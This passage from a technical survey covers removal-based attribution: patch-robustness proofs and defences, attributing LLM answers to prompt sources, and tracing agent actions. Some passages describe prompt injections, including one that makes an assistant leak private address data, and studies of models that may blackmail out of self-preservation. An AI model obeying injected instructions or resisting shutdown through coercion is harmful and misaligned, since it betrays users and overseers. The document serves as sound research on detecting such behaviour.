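| 2×2 | 40% | 24 | 6 | 127 seconds |
| 5×5 | 5% | 25 | 5 | 123 seconds |
| 5×5 | 40% | 8 | 22 | 340 seconds |

Finding a counterexample took 12 to 97 seconds on average. In the last row, 7% of the solver calls timed out, rising to 23% with a network of 1,100 units and a 50% change. Guo and colleagues' tables have no column for undecided images, so it is unclear how they counted an image when some of its calls timed out.

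Even a 40% change can't turn a black pixel white, so most of these proofs do not cover an arbitrary sticker. When Guo and colleagues allowed changes of up to 100% in a 2×2 patch, the smallest digit network failed on 7 of the 30 images and the largest on 5.

The solver adds the most when colours can vary. For a patch of one known colour, a 28×28 image has 784 whole-pixel positions, and a tester can try them all in under a second at 1,000 passes a second. OccRob took 113 seconds to analyse a 5×5 patch of this kind on the 600-unit network, and the only cases it added were positions between pixels. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a single shared colour also makes the problem less complex for binarized networks, whose units have only two possible outputs. For ReLU networks, Guo and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete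 even with a single shared colour.

OccRob's largest network had 1,300 ReLU units. Later tools work with larger or different networks but check less. *ModelVerification.jl* (2024) reports tests of two ResNets on CIFAR-10 photographs with a 6×6 black block, which the researchers placed at random instead of checking every position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) extends proofs under local occlusion to networks that locate particular points on an object.

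### PatchCleanser: masks as a defence

An attacker can print a patch that makes a classifier fail and stick it on a real object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against this by covering parts of the image. The patch may contain any pixels and lie anywhere in the image, but the defender has to know its maximum size.

The defender first needs a set of masks such that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask are

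s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224×224 image. With six masks along each side, s is 33 and m is 64, so 36 masks are enough for all 37,249 whole-pixel positions. The defence then has three steps:

1. Run the classifier once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
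3. If no mask passes step 2, return the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues proved that this procedure always returns the correct label, whatever the patch, if the classifier labels the *clean* image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. The argument starts from the mask that covers the whole patch, called M here. With M in place, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so the label is correct with M alone and with M plus any other mask. A wrong answer is then impossible at each step:

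- **Step 1.** The labels can't all be wrong, because the label with M is correct.
- **Step 2.** If some other mask gives a wrong label, adding M to it removes the patch and gives the correct one. The label has changed, so the defence rejects that mask.
- **Step 3.** If the majority were wrong, M would be one of the masks that differ from it. M's label would stay correct under every second mask, so step 2 would already have returned it.

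Checking the condition with k masks takes k + k(k − 1)/2 forward passes, so 36 masks take 36 + 630 = 666 passes per photograph. At 1,000 passes a second, checking 50,000 photographs takes about nine hours. Because one of the masks removes the patch completely, the 666 passes cover every possible content of the patch, which no number of sampled patches could do.

### Certified accuracy and cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition. The table shows it for a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, where the model's accuracy without any defence is 84.8%.

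| Largest patch, as a share of the image | Accuracy on clean photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The best earlier defence had a certified accuracy of 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image, and it classified only 54.6% of clean photographs correctly. The newer defence has a certified accuracy of 62.1%, and its accuracy under attack may be higher because an attack might still fail on some of the other 38% of photographs. Its certified accuracy falls to 20.5% when the patch covers a quarter of the image.

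In use, the defence needs only 36 passes if all the labels agree, and 35 more for each mask whose label differs from the majority. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per photograph. Using four larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but larger masks hide more of the picture, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Two patches are much harder to defend against than one. The defense must then use pairs of masks, and the certificate requires the correct label under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that takes 66,711 passes through the model, compared with 666 for one patch. In a test on 500 photographs, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against a single 2% patch. The guarantee also no longer holds if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed.

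Some defences guarantee only that they will detect a patch. Minority Reports, which also uses masks, certified 74.3% of the photographs in this weaker sense. But an attacker can trigger its warning repeatedly, which would be a serious problem for a driverless car. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (2025) notes that among defences that recover the label, those based on masks have overtaken those that count votes from different parts of the image.

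*CertMask* (2025) improves on the masks and reports 75.5% certified accuracy for a vision transformer against a 2% patch, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier defence for transformers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-mask method to photographs with several correct labels.

PatchCleanser's certificate also requires a clean image and its correct label, so it can't cover a new photograph that may already contain a patch. Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often the defence will work in practice. *MRCert* (2026) presents the first mask-based defence that can certify a recovered label for an already patched image.

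### Network size

The table lists the largest network for which these studies obtained each kind of proof.

| What the proof guarantees | Largest network | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal sufficient subset | A small convolutional network for traffic signs (VeriX) | 3.6 hours |
| A sufficient subset that may be too large | 106,416 ReLU units (VeriX with bounds), and a ResNet for CIFAR-10 (FAME) | 2.4 hours for the first |
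| The same label for every position and allowed colouring of a patch | 1,300 ReLU units, fully connected (OccRob) | About 40 seconds to 5 minutes |
| The correct label despite any patch up to a set size | A vision transformer for 224×224 photographs (PatchCleanser) | 666 forward passes |

The first three proofs have to account for the units inside the network, so they become harder as the network grows. PatchCleanser's proof uses only the classifier's outputs, so the number of passes is the same for any classifier, and a tester could certify one that is available only over the internet. But the guarantee applies to the whole masking procedure, and the same classifier without the masks may still give the wrong label to an image that contains the patch.

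## From 2023: removing parts of prompts and long documents

A language model's answer can depend on only one of a hundred documents in its prompt. To find that document, a tester can remove one at a time and check how the answer changes, much as Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of a photograph after another. The change is harder to score here because the output is a passage of text rather than a single probability. Each pass over a long prompt also takes far more computation than a pass over a photograph.

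The features can be words, sentences or whole documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls them sources and distinguishes those that cause a statement from those that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but removing the misread sentence still changes the output. If the model answers from what it learned in training, removing sources makes little difference.

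### Scoring a fixed answer or sampling new ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token according to a set of probabilities. To get a number out of a text, testers usually keep the original answer R fixed and compare its probability with and without source s:

score(s) = log p(R | question, all sources) − log p(R | question, all sources except s)

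The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 on the full prompt and 0.1 and 0.9 without the source. The products are 0.72 and 0.09, and the score is log 8, or about 2.1. Because the answer is already written, a single forward pass gives all the token probabilities. To score one statement in a longer answer, the tester multiplies only that statement's token probabilities and leaves the text before it in place.

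Scoring removals against a fixed answer also counts changes in wording. If a removal makes the model likely to write "nineteen" instead of "19", the score is high even though the meaning is the same. The tester also needs the token probabilities, which some companies that offer models online do not provide.

The alternative is to generate new answers and compare them with the old ones. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example with an arithmetic problem about workers assembling a puzzle. It removes one part of the prompt at a time, samples five answers each time and counts how many differ from the model's usual answer of 1. Removing a required unit conversion changed all five answers, while removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed none.

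Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one answer in five, although nobody could solve the problem without them. With nothing to calculate, the model gave small numbers, and the usual answer was also small. Five samples can also miss an effect. If a removal changes the answer 20% of the time, all five samples will show no change in about a third of tests.

### The cost of a long prompt

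A leave-one-out test on a prompt of 100 sources, each 500 tokens long, runs the model once on the full 50,000 tokens and 100 times on the 49,500 tokens left when one source is removed, for a total of 5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, explaining one answer costs $5, and explaining a thousand costs $5,000.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, estimate the arithmetic as

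operations = 2 × P × T × n × (n − 1)

where P is the number of values the model learned in training, T is the number of tokens per source and n is the number of sources. For a model with 70 billion such values, the example takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the total, because the tester needs twice as many passes and each one is twice as long. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which adds a good deal in long prompts.

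The tester can avoid repeating some of this work by reusing stored results, as Krypton does for convolutional networks. In a language model that processes text from left to right, removing a source affects everything after it but nothing before it. For every token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which later tokens use. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

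If the tester removes source 60, the stored numbers for sources 1 to 59 are still valid, but the model has to process sources 61 to 100 again because their keys and values contain information from source 60. Deleting only source 60's stored numbers would be faster but would leave that information in the later ones. Removing the last source requires almost no new work, and removing the first requires nearly a full pass. Over all 100 removals, the model processes 500 × (99 + 98 + … + 0), or about 2.5 million tokens, half the original total. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times in practice.

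### ContextCite: random removals and a sparse fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, applies LIME's linear fit to prompts but gives every mask the same weight:

1. Draw a random mask that keeps each source with a probability of 1/2, and delete the other sources.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original answer.
3. Repeat this for n masks, and convert each p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
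4. Fit a weighted sum of the sources to the results with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero.

Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, the prompt contained 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica, and 32 masks were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can here because nearly all the weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, even in long prompts.

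Each mask deletes about half the prompt, so running 32 masks on the 50,000-token example means processing about 800,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the leave-one-out total.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA and HotpotQA contain questions about Wikipedia articles, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarise. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Using 64 to 256 masks could improve the results. The comparison used two measures. The first is how well the scores predict the effect of new random removals, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to random removals. The second is fairer and measures how far the answer's probability falls after removing the top one, three or five sources.

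Llama-3-8B answered questions more accurately when it tried again with only the sources that ContextCite scored highest. When prompts contained injected instructions, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore everything else, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. A person still has to read the top-ranked text to tell whether it is an injection, because a legitimate source that contains the answer also scores high.

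ContextCite was less accurate when its sources were single words rather than sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a sparse sum fits less well for words because a statement may depend on many of them, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

### AttriBoT: groups and smaller models

Liu and colleagues kept the leave-one-out score but looked for ways to estimate it with less computation. Besides reusing keys and values, their system AttriBoT removes sources in groups. It scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then tests single sentences in a prompt containing only those paragraphs. If the 100 sources in the example form ten groups and the tester keeps two, the model reads 450,000 tokens in the group stage and 190,000 in the single-source stage, together about an eighth of the tokens in the full test.

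This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family. The large model generates the answer, and the small one computes its probabilities. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. A more careful option uses the small model to discard most of the sources and the large one to test the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only ten sources, these included 85% of the ones with unusually high scores in the large model.

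Combining these methods made the test more than 300 times as fast, so scoring the sources took a thirtieth as long as writing the answer. Liu and colleagues found that agreement with the sentences people had marked as important in HotpotQA fell by only 10% with such a speed-up.

The AttriBoT paper also reports that its method matches ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But it measures accuracy by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates something different, a source's average effect when about half of the other sources are missing. The comparison is useful to someone who wants leave-one-out scores, but it doesn't show which method's scores describe the model better.

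A small model's scores are also least reliable as evidence about the large model where the two differ. If the large model combines two distant facts and the small one can't, the small model's scores may miss one of them. Grouping can also miss redundant sources. If two paragraphs state the same fact, AttriBoT could discard both at the first stage.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: combinations of sources

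In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. Scoring each word separately gives both credit but doesn't show that they depend on each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) also scores combinations of words, but it can't try every one, because 100 words form about 75 million sets of five.

Their method writes the model's output on a mask m as a sum over sets of features T:

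f(m) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of features in T that m keeps)

This is a Fourier transform, and the size of F(T) shows how much the set T matters. For the OR function, the coefficient is 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for each of {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The coefficient for {A, B} reflects the redundancy between A and B. A linear fit omits it and explains only two thirds of the variation in the output.

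SPEX can search so many sets because only a few coefficients are large. It runs the model on structured collections of masks, and the outputs from each collection give the sum of many coefficients. Most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To identify the set that a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX flips chosen features in all the masks, keeping those that were removed and removing those that were kept. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features, so a series of flips identifies the set. SPEX chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, so it can recover the set even if some of the signs are wrong.

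Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with inputs of up to about 1,000 features. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the output on new masks up to 20% better than methods that score each feature alone. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the top-scoring set of three sentences was the same three that people had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also examined an error by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The prompt changed the well-known trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that one should *not* pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX gave a negative score to the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the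 original problem. The scores are consistent with this, but describing the same situation without the familiar words would be a stronger test.

SPEX needs about 20,000 passes for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that when a large set of features matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. When they removed one feature from the strongest combinations in their samples, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits a series of small trees to the outputs, and reads the coefficients from the trees.

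The experiments used 2 to 8 times n × log₂(n) masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. ProxySPEX predicted outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Butler and colleagues warn that the trees do worse when a combination matters but its subsets do not, and that people find combinations harder to interpret than single scores.

The table applies the methods to the 50,000-token example. It assumes the tester deletes the removed sources, so random masks halve the prompt's length on average.

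| Method | Passes | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of ten, then single sources | 32 | 0.7 million |
| ContextCite, 32 masks | 32 | 0.8 million |
| Leave-one-out, reusing keys and values | 101 | 2.5 million |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 5 million |
| ContextCite, 256 masks | 256 | 6.4 million |
| ProxySPEX | About 2,000 | 50 million |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | 500 million |

A tester who suspects redundancy can remove the ten most promising sources two at a time, which makes only 45 pairs, instead of running SPEX on everything.

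### Broken text and written reasoning

Deleting text can also damage what remains. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a passage about the musician Steven Wilson goes on to say "he became known as the founder". If the tester removes the sentence that names him, it is unclear who "he" is, and the score also reflects the damage to the next sentence. Testers can reduce the problem by removing sentences or documents rather than single words. Kang and colleagues replaced each removed word with a marker for a hidden word. This suits their film-review model, which was trained with such markers, better than a model like Llama, which learned only to continue ordinary text.

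Testers can avoid broken text when the model wrote the passage itself, because it can also write a replacement. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used such replacements to find out which sentences of the reasoning affect the answer:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before sentence S, let the model continue to a final answer, and repeat this 100 times.
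2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence whose meaning differs from that of S.
3. Cut the reasoning off just after S and collect another 100 answers.
4. Compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log(p/q), where p and q are the shares of each answer without and with S.

If 80% of the answers are "20 bits" and 20% are "19 bits" without the sentence, and the shares are 10% and 90% with it, the importance is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(2/9), or about 1.4. A sentence that doesn't change these shares scores 0.

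They used a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of one such solution generates about 30 million tokens, if the continuations average half the solution's length.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step had the most influence. Calculations had less, because the plan had often already determined them. In an older test, which interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces the model to answer at once, calculations matter most.

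In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 13 of the model's reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of correct answers rose sharply there. The forced-answer test missed this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion.

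Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking all later text from attending to a sentence. The results agreed in direction with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was 0.20. Blocking measures a sentence's direct effect on later ones and puts the model in an unfamiliar state, so a weak correlation is not surprising.

The ranking of sentence types may not hold for other tasks. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the analysis to questions with premises that contradict the facts. Sentences that recalled facts or expressed doubt had the most influence. When the prompt included an instruction to first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation had the most influence instead.

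*Thought Branches* (2025) applied resampling to scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader might well take them for the motive. The paper also measured a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times a tester has to resample before the sentence's content stops reappearing. Hand edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

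It also reports on some prompts containing a hint that changed the answer although the reasoning never mentioned it. The hint influenced the reasoning gradually, and the influence persisted after the tester removed the hint. A tester who deletes part of a prompt but keeps the old reasoning can therefore underestimate that part's effect.

### Changes of format and wording

A tester can apply metamorphic testing to prompts by changing details that should not affect the answer, instead of removing information. Typical changes are adding spaces, introducing typos, rewording the prompt, or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that can answer the question should pick the same option in all of them.

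In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so comparing two models with a single format can be misleading. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the best and worst prompts for the larger Llama-2-70B-chat differed by 45 points.

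The effects on 2025 models are smaller but still present. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered eight standard benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the meaning. In a check of samples, mostly by a language model and partly by experts, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompts to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

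| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The figures are for the worst variant, so they overstate what a typical user would see. GPT-5 also ran with almost no reasoning and might do better at its usual settings. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing raised its accuracy, but the average drop caused by three kinds of word change shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Among the six open-weight models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

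Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two. The total variance is 0.1875, and differences between versions of the same question account for 0.125, or two thirds. In the benchmarks, this share was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so the share includes random variation and is an upper limit on the effect of the wording.

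### What triggered an agent's action

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email or a payment system. When it does something unwanted, an engineer can search its history for the cause. Asking another language model to find the faulty step works poorly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark, and notes that the agent usually decides on a harmful action in a different step from the one that carries it out.

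Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, keep the action fixed and measure its log-probability as the history grows. The score of step i is

gain(i) = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

The model can reuse its keys and values from one step to the next, so this takes little more compute than reading the history once. But the gain is measured in only one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over. If two steps contain the same decisive information, the earlier one may get all the credit.

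Qian and colleagues then test single sentences within the highest-scoring steps. For each sentence, they add the loss from removing it to a measure of how well the sentence on its own supports the action. The second term lets a sentence score well even if another sentence makes it redundant.

In one of their cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The most influential step was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid off, and the most influential sentence was the user's statement that it had helped them earn $800. In another case, an assistant was asked to read an email and sent private address data to an outsider. The method traced this to a sentence in the email instructing the assistant to ignore its previous instructions.

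As a check on the sentence rankings, five people marked the sentences they thought had caused the action in eight agent histories. The method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages would fit 15 and 13 cases out of 16, so the lead is weak evidence. The five people could also have been wrong in the same way as the method.

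Keeping the action fixed can't show what the agent would have done instead. Shah's tool changes one step, reruns the agent from there many times, and reports the change in outcomes with a confidence interval. It can also estimate Shapley values to divide credit between interacting steps. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses a similar method on false statements in the work of scientific agents. It removes a suspect claim, restores the agent's memory to its state just before that step, and checks whether the agent now reaches the correct answer.

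Engineers also use removal to shorten an agent's instructions. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies delta debugging to the descriptions that determine which set of instructions an agent loads for a task. It deletes clauses as long as the agent still loads the right set. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens the solved examples in a prompt in the same way. Delta debugging was designed for programs that give the same result every time. A language model may pass a test by luck, and the algorithm then deletes a clause the agent needed.

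### Separating an effect from chance

A log-probability is nearly the same on every run, but newly sampled answers vary even when the prompt does not, so accuracy can change by chance when a passage is removed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested 111 passages that an assistant had written in 30 conversations, removing them one at a time and running the final turn repeatedly with and without each passage. Accuracy changed by at least 25 percentage points in 16 cases, compared with an expected 9.3 by chance alone.

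Some passages affected the result, but more than half of the large effects could have been noise, and the average effect was only 2 points. In the study's controls, removing a passage without content made no significant difference, while removing a deliberately misleading one raised accuracy by 37 points. Such controls show that a test can detect a large effect, but not which of the 16 passages were really harmful.

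Sampling more answers reduces the error slowly. If a model is right about half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of n answers has a typical error of √(0.5/n), which is 32 percentage points with 5 answers and 7 with 100. Reducing it to 5 points takes 200 answers for each version of the prompt, or about 20,000 answers for 100 sources. When the model's probabilities are available, a tester can use log-probability scores to narrow the list to five sources and sample new answers only for those, which takes about 1,200 answers.
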